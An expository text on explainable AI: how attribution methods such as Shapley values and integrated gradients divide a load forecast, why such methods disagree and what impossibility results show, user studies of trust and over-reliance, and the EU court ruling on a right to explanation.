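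From 1973 to 2021, the portfolio's Sharpe ratio (its return above that of a safe investment, divided by its volatility) was 1.80, compared with 0.47 for the market. Risk, earnings, momentum (recent price trends) and seasonal momentum, four of the 20 groups of characteristics, accounted for 0.86 of the 1.33 difference. The sales and ownership groups reduced performance. Risk and momentum usually made large positive contributions until 2002 but often made negative ones afterwards.

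An input can have a large effect on a model's forecasts and still make them less accurate. The model may have fitted noise, as with the odd dates, or learned a relation that later weakened or reversed. A chart of ordinary Shapley values would show a large effect in either case, because the values are calculated from the forecasts without using the actual outcomes.

A negative contribution isn't enough reason to delete an input. It describes one trained model over one period, and a model retrained without the sales figures might make the same mistakes with correlated inputs. Buckmann and Joseph suggest that a modeller could use Shapley regression to find and remove inputs with negative coefficients. Doing so uses the test months to design the model, so the modeller needs later months to find out whether the change helped.

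## How an explanation can be tested, and what theory rules out

On the hot working day, the load formula forecasts 200 MW more than on the baseline day. The methods in the earlier sections divide that difference as follows:

| Method | Question it answers | T (MW) | W (MW) | L (MW) | Sum (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resetting one input | How far does the forecast fall if only this input returns to its baseline? | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
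| Adding one input | How far does the baseline forecast rise if only this input changes? | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gradient times distance | What if the slope on the hot working day held all the way to the baseline? | 200 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Integrated gradients | What does each input add if all three move together in a straight line? | 66.7 | 33.3 | 100 | 200 |
| Shapley values | What does each input add on average over all orders? | 50 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
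| Narrow surrogate | Which linear formula fits this day and the three cases one change away? | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Wide surrogate | Which linear formula best fits all eight grid days? | 50 | 50 | 100 | 200 |

The arithmetic in every row is correct. All the methods assign 100 MW to today's peak, because its effect doesn't depend on the other inputs. They differ only in what they assign to heat and the working day, which together add 100 MW, though neither adds anything alone.

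### Disagreement in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies who all used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Almost always, 22 of them applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. They usually meant that the explanations differed in the most important inputs, their order or their signs. One had seen a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. They rarely meant that the numbers differed, since 24 of the 25 thought numbers from different methods were not comparable.

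The researchers turned these descriptions into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the k most important inputs that two explanations have in common. In the table above, gradient times distance ranks heat first and integrated gradients rank today's peak first, so their agreement for k = 1 is 0. For k = 3, any two methods have an agreement of 1, because the model has only three inputs.

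Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets and eight models, and found that the methods often disagreed. They then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. The samples are small, but the participants worked with such tools.

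One response, proposed in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), is to train models so that explanation methods agree more, with the developer controlling how much disagreement remains. Methods agree more easily on simple models. For the linear regression fitted to the eight grid days, every method in the table gives 50 MW to heat, 50 MW to the working day and 100 MW to today's peak, but the regression forecasts 1175 MW for the hot working day instead of 1200 MW. A developer who trains for agreement should therefore check how much accuracy is lost.

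### One approximation, many neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, explain why methods disagree. They show that eight popular methods all fit a linear formula to the black box and differ only in where they fit it and what they try to match. LIME and Kernel SHAP both match forecasts on cases with some inputs switched off, but weight those cases differently. Gradient methods match slopes: plain gradients at the case itself, SmoothGrad at randomly perturbed points around it, and integrated gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the case. In the load example, the constant slopes that best match those along the line are their averages, 0.5, 6.67 and 33.3, which produce the integrated-gradients row of the table. DeepLIFT and several image methods don't fit this scheme.

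The researchers then prove what they call a "no free lunch" theorem. However well an explanation fits the black box in one neighbourhood, its error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error any formula of its type can achieve. On the load grid, every linear formula is wrong by at least 25 MW on at least one day. The narrow surrogate has no error on the four cases it was fitted to, but it is 100 MW too low on both cool days off. The theorem doesn't show that the neighbourhood with the large error matters. An engineer who cares only about small changes to the hot working day can ignore the cool days off.

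Han and colleagues conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile until the user has specified a neighbourhood. They suggest choosing methods that can recover the black box exactly when it is the same simple type of model as the explanation. This requirement is weak, because gradient times distance is exact for linear models yet assigns 400 MW for a difference of 200 MW in the load example. They also warn that, as far as they know, LIME programs don't hold back samples to check the fit, so the formula may fit a small sample well but the black box badly.

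### Deleting inputs, with and without retraining

Once the question is settled, the analyst has to check that the explanation is a correct answer to it. A common test is to replace the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and measure how much the forecast changes. A larger change counts as evidence for the ranking. Li and colleagues tested NVExplain this way.

On the hot working day, resetting any one input lowers the forecast by 100 MW, so the first deletion can't separate good rankings from bad ones. Resetting the top two inputs lowers it by 200 MW if they are today's peak and heat, but by only 100 MW if they are heat and the working day, because resetting either of those already removes their joint effect. The test therefore penalises an explanation for naming both conditions that together produce the effect. It also favours methods that use the same replacement values as the test.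 Like shuffling, it can create days unlike any in the records, so the forecast may move only because the input is strange.

The ROAR test ("remove and retrain") avoids strange inputs. The analyst deletes the inputs that the explanation ranks highest from all the records, trains a new model and measures how much less accurate it is than the original. But, as with refitting for permutation importance, the result doesn't describe the original model. In the records where hot days always follow high peaks, a new model can do without today's peak. ROAR would therefore count against an explanation that correctly ranked today's peak first for the load formula. Krishna and colleagues add that many users of explanations can't retrain the underlying model because they have no access to it.

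### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test that doesn't require knowing the correct explanation. If a map explains what a network has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the map. In the linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, for example, the slopes are the weights, so changing the weights changes the explanation.

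The researchers replace a trained network's weights with random ones and compare the maps before and after. They do this for the whole network, for one layer after another until all are random, and for single layers while the rest stay unchanged. In a second test, they compare the map with one from a network trained on shuffled labels, which have no real relation to the pictures. They measure similarity by the rank correlation of the pixels and two measures of visual structure.

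*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, reports that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps did not depend on the model's weights or the training data, although both methods had scored well on other measures. Both alter the slopes as they pass back through the network. A developer could not use such maps to find a fault in a network.

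Later work makes the failures less conclusive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the result depends on the pictures. If a picture contains only one object, a trained and an untrained network may both produce a map of that object, because there is little else to highlight. The study therefore used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer either. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) finds that results also depend on how the researcher randomises the weights.

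Passing the test shows that an explanation depends on the model, but not that it describes the model correctly. Gradient times distance would pass even with a total of 400 MW, because its numbers change whenever the weights do.

### Planting a known answer

A stricter test uses data or a model whose right explanation the researcher already knows. Shrikumar and colleagues did this by inserting motifs into simulated DNA. Such tests can reveal errors that the others miss, but the planted problems are usually simpler than real ones, and an explanation may be wrong because the network failed to learn the planted rule. Deciding what counts as the right explanation is also harder than it seems.

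Haufe and co-authors showed the difficulty in 2014 with a small example. One input, x₁, is the sum of some noise and the signal that the model should predict. The other, x₂, is the same noise alone. The best model is x₁ − x₂, which leaves only the signal. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable because it improves the prediction although it has no association with the signal by itself.

Suppose a utility uses a model to estimate a town's household demand from two meters, one measuring the combined demand of the households and a factory, and the other measuring the factory alone. Household demand averages 1000 MW and factory demand averages 100 MW. They vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 50 MW. On a day when the meters show 1250 and 150 MW, the model estimates household demand at 1100 MW, 100 MW above average. The attributions are +150 MW for the combined reading and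 −50 MW for the factory reading.

The factory's reading alone does not help predict household demand, so the typical error stays at 50 MW. The best linear prediction from the combined reading alone has a typical error of about 35 MW, and using both readings reduces the error to zero. Whether −50 MW is the right attribution for the factory therefore depends on what the user wants to know. It correctly describes the model, which subtracts the factory's reading, but it is not evidence that household demand tends to be low when the factory is busy.

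*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines an important input as one with a statistical association with the target. In a benchmark built on that definition, many popular methods performed poorly when the data contained suppressors. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives formulas for how common methods treat two correlated inputs, to find out which methods credit a suppressor. These results are a serious warning for scientists who use a model to learn about the world. They are weaker evidence against the methods as descriptions of a model, because any method that faithfully described x₁ − x₂ would have to give x₂ some credit and so would fail the benchmark.

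*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that a model may use an attribute only to remove its influence from other inputs, so a large attribution doesn't show that the model uses the attribute as a sign of the outcome. Counterfactuals can mislead in the same way. In the meter example, raising the factory's reading by 50 MW while the combined reading stays the same lowers the forecast by 50 MW. But if the factory really used 50 MW more, both readings would rise, and neither the forecast nor household demand would change.

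### How energy forecasters check their explanations

Most energy-forecasting studies use none of these tests. *A Four-Dimensional Analysis of Explainable AI in Energy Forecasting* (2025) reviews 50 peer-reviewed studies, published between 2020 and mid-2025, that explain forecasts of electricity load, energy prices or renewable generation. It reports that post-hoc methods had a 62 per cent share, and that SHAP was the most common. Most of the studies assumed that their explanations were reliable, and fewer than 15 per cent provided evidence that they were robust. 23 per cent reported how much computation the explanations took.

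The review describes some exceptions. One study of demand forecasts used additive neural networks and found that their explanations stayed consistent across forecast horizons in more than 99 per cent of cases. Another compared SHAP and LIME with the effects of actually changing the inputs. A third, on electricity prices, gives each forecast a trust score that measures how well its SHAP explanation matches the model's usual behaviour. According to the review, the score was good at identifying unreliable forecasts when market conditions changed. But the score can't show that an explanation is correct, because an inaccurate explanation method could make the same kind of error every day and still score well.

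The percentages are approximate (23 per cent of 50 isn't a whole number). A single reviewer chose the studies, using preset criteria, and extracted the data. Two weeks after the first screening, the same person rechecked a fifth of the papers excluded then and reached nearly the same decisions, but no second reviewer checked them. The gap is still large enough that a different reviewer would probably have found it too.

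### When attributions are no better than guessing

Even an exact attribution may not contain the information a user wants. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for methods that have two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference being explained. Linearity here means that the method treats each input separately whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of the inputs. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

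In the theorem, a user wants to know how a small change in one input affects the forecast, for instance whether another degree of heat would raise or lower it. The table shows heat's effect on the forecast at three temperatures for three load models that differ only in how heat affects a working day. The baseline is a cool working day.

| Heat term | At 29 °C (MW) | At 30 °C (MW) | At 31 °C (MW) | Attribution at 30 °C (MW) |
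|---|---|---|---|---|
| T² | 81 | 100 | 121 | 100 |
| 30·T − 2·T² | 108 | 100 | 88 | 100 |
| 10·T − T² | 9 | 0 | −11 | 0 |

Every complete and linear method gives these attributions, because the attributions depend only on the values at 20 and 30 °C. The first two models have the same attribution, but another degree of heat raises one forecast and lowers the other. In the third model, heat has an attribution of zero, although the forecast is falling by about 10 MW per degree.

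The theorem generalises this. For any behaviour near the explained case and any attribution, a sufficiently rich class of models contains a model that has both. Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's conclusion as a statistical test with two success rates. Sensitivity is the rate at which the test detects the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the rate at which it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent. For a test that uses only the attribution,

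specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where both rates are for the least favourable model in the class. Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for each, and no use of the attribution can guarantee a better combination.

The proof assumes that the input can vary continuously and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest. It also assumes that the model class includes functions that behave in any chosen way near the case being explained and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition, but linear models don't, and their attributions are informative.

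Attributions might work better on trained networks than in the worst case over all possible models, so the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test cases per network, they moved one input up and down by as much as a tenth of its range and checked whether the attributions had predicted the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on the images. The experiments tested small changes, which suit methods that describe a model only near a given case, so the results don't show that SHAP is worse for other purposes.

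People use attributions to answer such questions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied cancer trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that the corresponding eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival. The Shapley values alone can't justify this conclusion, although the theorem doesn't show that it was wrong.

Their remedy is to run the model on the changed cases. Suppose its output can change by at most K per unit of the input, and the user wants to know whether it changes by at least ε when the input moves by up to δ. With n random trials, the test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of at least

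1 − (1 − 2ε/(K·δ))ⁿ

With K = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials are enough for 92 per cent. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together, and the researchers estimate that ten inputs need about 20,000. An engineer can therefore answer a question about one input directly with a few trials, but checking a whole picture for hidden influences would take many more.

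### When an explanation narrows down the possibilities

Günther and colleagues ask more generally whether an explanation tells the user anything new about the model. They start with a class of models that the user considers possible, such as all decision trees with at most three levels of questions. The user first rules out every model that would have given a different forecast, then every remaining model that would have had a different explanation.

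Ruling out a few odd models isn't enough. The researchers call an explanation informative only if the models that remain after it are, as a class, less complex than those that remained after the forecast alone. They measure complexity by how well a class can fit pure chance:

R = E[ max over f of (1/n)·Σ σᵢ·f(xᵢ) ]

Here x₁ to xₙ are randomly drawn cases, each σᵢ is set to +1 or −1 by a coin toss, and the maximum is over the models in the class. If the outputs lie between −1 and 1, a class that can match any sequence of tosses has a complexity of 1. A class with one model has a complexity of 0, because its chance matches and mismatches with the tosses average out. This measure is called Rademacher complexity.

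Under this definition, an explanation can be faithful and still worthless. For example, "The forecast is 1200 MW because the model outputs 1200 MW" is accurate but rules out nothing. At the other extreme, if the user knows that the model is linear, the forecast and the slopes at a single case determine the whole model.

Slopes are not informative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable, meaning it has a slope everywhere. A tiny change to the model near the explained case can give it any slope there without affecting its output on the other sampled cases. For example, adding the ripple 0.1·sin(1000·T) to the load formula changes no forecast by more than 0.1 MW, but it changes the slope for heat at 30 °C on a working day from 20 to about −75 MW per degree.

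SHAP is also vulnerable, although it uses forecasts from much of the input space. The SHAP values for a case depend only on the model's overall average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one input value with that case. A decision tree of unlimited depth can fit any sample of other cases in boxes too small to include such points, so its SHAP values give no information about how it treats those cases. Günther and colleagues prove the same for additive models built from such trees, even though SHAP recovers each input's contribution to those models exactly. They also give an example in which two inputs are always equal in the data, and the model's behaviour on combinations that never occur can produce almost any SHAP values, as with hot days after low peaks in the load example.

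Two other kinds of explanation fail for similar reasons. An anchor is a rule that describes a region around the case in which the model mostly gives the same classification, such as "on working days above 29 °C, the forecast exceeds the limit 95 per cent of the time". A very deep tree can behave in any way in the remaining 5 per cent. A counterfactual found by an ordinary search gives the classification of one more case, which hardly restricts how a flexible model behaves on others.

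### What restores the information

Explanations become informative again if the user knows that the model is simple in the right way. When the explanation is a slope, the user must know a limit on how fast the slope can change (the model's curvature), because a limit on its steepness alone isn't enough. In the load formula, the slope for heat on a working day changes by 2 MW per degree for each degree. If the engineer knew that it could never change faster, the forecast of 1200 MW and the slope of 20 MW per degree would bound the forecasts for cooler working days with the same peak.

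| Temperature (°C) | Lowest possible forecast (MW) | Highest possible forecast (MW) | Actual forecast (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 1179 | 1181 | 1181 |
| 25 | 1075 | 1125 | 1125 |
| 20 | 900 | 1100 | 1100 |

The bounds are narrow near the explained day and nearly useless ten degrees away. Günther and colleagues also show that SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals are informative for trees with a fixed maximum depth. This result is less helpful for boosted trees, because a single tree equivalent to 500 trees of depth six could be up to 3,000 levels deep.

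The alternative is to strengthen the explanation by having it cover a whole region. An anchor that holds without exception is informative even for trees of unlimited depth, because it fixes the model's classification throughout the region. A counterfactual is also informative if the provider guarantees that it is the nearest one, because the classification then can't change anywhere closer to the case. For slopes, the provider can state a radius within which they change no faster than a given rate. Ordinary software gives none of these guarantees. Programs that search for counterfactuals, for instance, usually stop at a nearby case without proving that it is the nearest.

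*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, proves that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, in the load records where hot days always follow high peaks, one formula that fits ignores temperature, and another ignores today's peak. A faithful ranking has to put today's peak above temperature for the first formula and below it for the second, so it changes whenever retraining switches between them. A ranking that stays the same is wrong about at least one formula, unless it leaves the two inputs unranked. The proof has been checked by computer, which guards against logical errors but doesn't show how often real models differ this much.

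### What practitioners can reply

Some practitioners would object that an explanation only has to give the reasons for one forecast, not reveal the rest of the model. Günther and colleagues answer that the methods run the model on other cases, so the explanation inevitably depends on how the model behaves on those cases. They also believe that nobody can judge an explanation method by looking at each explanation in isolation. The objection still has some merit for a user who wants only the arithmetic of a forecast, because Shapley values give an exact answer to the question in their row of the table, whatever else the model does.

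Practitioners also know more than the theorems assume, because they have a particular trained model, often with a known depth or architecture, and can run it as often as they like. But knowing the architecture isn't always enough, since ordinary neural networks are flexible enough for Bilodeau's theorem to apply. An explanation also counts as "informative" if it lowers the complexity at all, even by a trivial amount. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't yet measure how informative an explanation is, or how much curvature a model can have before its slopes become useless in practice.

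An engineer could report a tested range along with the slope. Running the load model at each whole degree from 28 to 32 °C shows that each degree adds between 17 and 23 MW. This check would miss a sharp spike between two of these temperatures, so a guarantee for the whole range also requires a limit on how fast the model can change. Designers can build such limits into a network, and researchers have trained accurate image classifiers with low curvature.

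## Whether explanations help the people who use them

An explanation can describe a model correctly and still do nothing for its reader. Researchers who test explanations on people have measured four main outcomes. For an engineer using the load forecast, they would be:

- Simulation: can the engineer predict what the model will do in a new case? At 28 °C, with the other inputs unchanged, the right answer is 1164 MW.
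- Error detection: does the engineer notice when a forecast is wrong?
- Decisions: does the engineer start the reserve power station on the right days more often?
- Trust: how much confidence does the engineer report in the model?

Being able to predict a model's output doesn't necessarily help people catch its errors. Suppose a clerk has entered a public holiday as a working day, so the model forecasts demand of 1200 MW instead of 1100. A list of Shapley values that attributes 50 MW to the working day might reveal the mistake. But if a large factory will be closed tomorrow, the list won't help, because the model has no input for the closure. An engineer who can predict the model's output perfectly would miss the closure too.

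### Trust and reliance

Researchers measure whether people trust an AI system more often than whether they rely on it. The outcomes table in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists 29 studies that measured trust, 23 that measured task performance and two that measured reliance. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) covers 90 studies, of which 60 used questionnaires to measure trust.

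More trust in a model is an improvement only if the model is reliable enough to justify it. Over-reliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. An explanation that makes people more likely to accept any output reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants who trusted the system more were better at using its advice to correct their own mistakes, but worse at keeping a right answer when the advice was wrong. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found both problems in one study. Participants did not follow the AI in about half the cases where it was right, and followed it in about a third of those where it was wrong.

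### Seeing inside a price model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested readable models in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, with hypotheses registered in advance. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in a New York neighbourhood with help from a linear regression that used either two inputs or eight. They saw either its coefficients or only its forecasts. All versions gave the same forecast for almost every apartment, so only the presentation differed.

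The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. The others guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its forecast and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the coefficients of the two-input model were much better at guessing its forecasts. The published test statistics imply a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. But these participants followed the model's forecasts no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box. Following them more closely would have helped, because on ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the people adjusting its forecasts.

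The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its forecast was far too high. People who saw the coefficients corrected this error less than people who didn't. The difference was about 0.2 standard deviations, and about 0.3 in a second experiment with 750 people and lower apartment prices.

The researchers suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the odd apartment. Alternatively, people who could simulate the model might have fixed on its excessive price before giving their own. When the researchers dropped the simulation step in the fourth experiment, with 800 people, the harm remained, at about 0.4 standard deviations. Distraction is therefore the likelier cause, at least for laypeople and this simple model. An engineer who works with the same model every day may not find two coefficients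 distracting.

### Explanations and over-reliance

Many earlier experiments had found that people make better decisions with explanations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in nearly all of these experiments, the AI alone did better than people working with it. In one study of deceptive reviews, people were right 51.1 per cent of the time alone and 74.6 per cent with the AI, but the AI alone was right 87.0 per cent of the time. In such a study, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will tend to raise their score, even if it doesn't help them recognise when the AI is wrong.

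They therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well: judging whether reviews of beers and books were positive, and answering questions from a law-school entrance exam. They recruited 1,626 people and, after screening, had about 100 in each condition. On the beer reviews, unaided people were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence were right 89 per cent of the time. Those who also saw highlighted words chosen by LIME were right 88 per cent of the time, which is not a significant difference.

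The average combined two opposite effects. Explanations of the AI's recommendation tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate on the beer reviews and exam questions when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations helped even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see its mistakes there themselves.

A made-up case shows how such effects can cancel out. Suppose an AI is right on 84 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and a user accepts 90 per cent of its right answers and rejects 60 per cent of its wrong ones. The user gets 85.2 questions right on average. If explanations lead the user to accept 92 per cent of the right answers but reject only 50 per cent of the wrong ones, the average becomes 85.3. Accuracy has barely changed, but the user now catches fewer of the AI's mistakes, which is a bad trade when a missed mistake has serious consequences.

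Explanations can look more helpful when judged by user ratings than by accuracy. On the beer reviews, 70 per cent of participants called the AI's help useful when it came with explanations written by a person and adapted to the AI's confidence, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only the confidence. The participants who saw explanations were not significantly more accurate.

### Newer experiments and meta-analyses

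Those results are for the text classifiers and highlighted words of 2020. Newer systems can produce explanations in fluent sentences, but at least one experiment found the same pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications and was right in 75 per cent of cases. With written explanations, people followed right advice 74.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.9 per cent without them. They overrode wrong advice 37.7 per cent of the time, compared with 40.0 per cent. The explanations improved accuracy because most of the advice was right, but they did not make people better at telling good advice from bad. Even with explanations, people were right at most 65 per cent of the time, so they would have done better to accept every recommendation.

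The researchers also showed some participants the separate judgements the AI drew from the photographs and from the specifications. People followed the AI more when the two agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement did not indicate accuracy. Disagreement, which might have made people more careful, did not change their decisions.

*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) lists several other experiments in which explanations did improve accuracy or reliance, but describes the overall results as contrasting. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments. It found that AI assistance improved people's performance, but that adding explanations to the predictions brought no further improvement.

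Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments on the wider question of whether people working with an AI do better than either alone. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two, by 0.23 standard deviations. It did better than the people alone when they were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

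Their update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers generative AI, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with an AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with an AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. The gain over people alone was larger in studies where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

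This is the best recent evidence in favour of explanations, but it doesn't show that the explanations caused the gain. Studies with explanations may differ from the others in their tasks, participants or AI systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. AI agents found and coded the papers, with only limited checking by people. The analysis also excludes experiments with simple predictive models, so it covers chatbots better than the forecasting models that an analyst would explain with a SHAP chart.

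### A test on forecasts

Few user experiments involve time-series forecasts. *TSFeatLIME* (Ma, McAreavey and Liu, 2024) adapted LIME to such forecasts and tested the explanations on 160 people, half of them with a background in computer science. Participants saw a line chart of the previous 12 months and a neural network's forecast for the next month. They then took a test scored out of eight, with questions such as whether the forecast would rise, remain stable or fall if sales in December 2016 had been higher. Half the participants from each background also saw how much weight the surrogate model gave to past values, and got written feedback after wrong answers.

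The explanations raised scores among people without a computer science background (p = 0.021). Based on the published statistics, a randomly chosen member of this group who had explanations would outscore one who didn't about 65 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. For computer scientists the figure was 50 per cent, or no effect (p = 0.958).

Ma and colleagues conclude that the explanations were more effective for people without the background, but they don't report the test of the difference between the two groups that this claim requires. A rough calculation from their figures gives a p-value of about 0.1, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The feedback may also account for some of the improvement, because it showed people when they were wrong and how to read the weights.

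Participants only had to predict which way the network's forecast would move, not decide whether to believe it or what to do about it. Bansal and colleagues warn that results from such substitute tasks can mislead, because an explanation that helps people guess a model's output may not help them make decisions. *Evaluating explainability of time series models*, by Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues, came closer to real use by testing explanations at two industrial sites, but with only 14 control-room operators.

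### How often researchers test on people

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus, a database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers with terms for explainable or interpretable AI in the title or abstract. Only 253 of these also contained a phrase such as "human experiment", "user feedback" or "end-user evaluation". Three people read each of the 253 and agreed that 128, or 0.7 per cent of the original 18,254, had tested their methods on people.

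The true share is probably higher, because the search didn't include the phrase "user study". It would have missed TSFeatLIME, judging by the paper's abstract, which calls its experiment a user study. The total also includes papers that never claimed to help a user. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would bring the share to only 7 per cent. They also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five had tested on users. That figure is probably the better guide for such conferences, because it came from reading the papers instead of filtering them by phrase.

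Tests on people can also be poor. Of the 128 papers, 13 didn't report how many people took part. Some tested only two or three experts, and others just asked participants whether they found the method explainable.

### Explanations for developers

Some explanations are used only by specialists. Suh and colleagues accept that scientists who use explanations to discover how something works can check the discovery directly. A developer can also treat an explanation as a lead and test it on the data, so even an unreliable method may be worth using if the checks take little effort. The right measure is then how many faults developers find with the explanation, and how quickly, compared with developers who work without it.

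Explanations have helped in individual cases. Caruana and colleagues found the asthma rule by reading a model, and Sundararajan and colleagues traced identical attributions to a flaw in a chemistry network. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' participants did worse when they could see the model's coefficients, but the researchers used those coefficients to work out which apartments the model would overprice.

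Ordinary data scientists have had more trouble. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 of them a model that predicted high incomes from US census data, with either the plots of an additive model or SHAP charts. The researchers had planted common faults in the data and asked questions meant to lead the participants to those faults.

| Problem | What the researchers did | Number who found it (of 11) |
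|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with the average, 38 | 4 |
| Outdated data | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 |
| Duplicate categories | Used three different names for federal employees | 1 |
| Redundant inputs | Included education in two forms | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Grouped weekly working hours into four wide bands | 3 |
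| Too few cases to learn from | Asked for improvements based on 20 misclassified people | 8 |

Most participants recognised that 1994 data might be out of date, but they could have known that without a chart. No more than four found any of the faults planted in the data. The study had no group without a tool, so it can't show whether the charts helped a little or not at all.

In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, few could accurately describe what the explanation tools' charts showed. Respondents leaned towards deploying the model even after noticing something suspicious, or when the researchers had manipulated the explanations until they made no sense. More experienced respondents were less inclined to do so. Some users trusted the tools because they were public and their charts looked professional. Kaur et al. (2024) cite several other studies in which practitioners or lay users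 misused or over-trusted such tools.

### Designs that have helped

The best-supported improvement is a warning about unusual cases. In the fourth apartment experiment, some participants saw a message that an apartment's combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. They corrected the model's error more than the others did, and seeing the coefficients no longer made a significant difference. A load forecaster could give a similar warning when a hot day follows a low peak and the records contain no such day. But the researchers wrote their warnings by hand, and an automatic detector would miss some unusual cases and raise false alarms on ordinary ones.

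Asking people for their own estimate first may also help. In the third apartment experiment, 1,000 people priced all the apartments before they learned that a model existed. Those who then saw its coefficients were no worse at correcting its errors than those who did not. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the warning, because no group in that experiment saw the model first.

Asking for an estimate first resembles cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a case before they can accept the advice. According to Mishra and colleagues, cognitive forcing reduces over-reliance but takes more effort. They also cite research suggesting that people's reliance depends more on whether they can check a claim independently than on whether it comes with an explanation. To help the engineer check the load forecast, the system could show actual demand on similar past days beside the attributions.

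Bansal and colleagues varied the explanation with the AI's confidence. People always saw reasons for the AI's recommendation, and when its confidence was low they also saw reasons for the second most likely answer. They agreed with uncertain recommendations less often, as intended, but this helps only if they can then find the right answer, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

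## What the law asks of an explanation, and whether outsiders can check it

A rejected loan applicant depends on the lender for an explanation and may not get one unless the law requires it. European and US law both require explanations, but they differ in what an explanation must contain and who is entitled to one.

### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Article 15(1)(h) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed over whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in a recital, an introductory passage that is not legally binding. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022)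 wrote that the EU's highest court would have to settle the question.

The Court of Justice of the European Union answered the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known in the judgment as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment. The agency told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score indicating very good credit standing, the opposite of the assessment behind the refusal. CK had won a final judgment in Austria in October 2019 but was still trying to have it enforced when the European court ruled in February 2025.

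The Court held that the GDPR gives people like CK a right to an explanation. The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, so that she can understand the decision and contest it. It has this duty even if the calculation is complex. A complex formula alone or a description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

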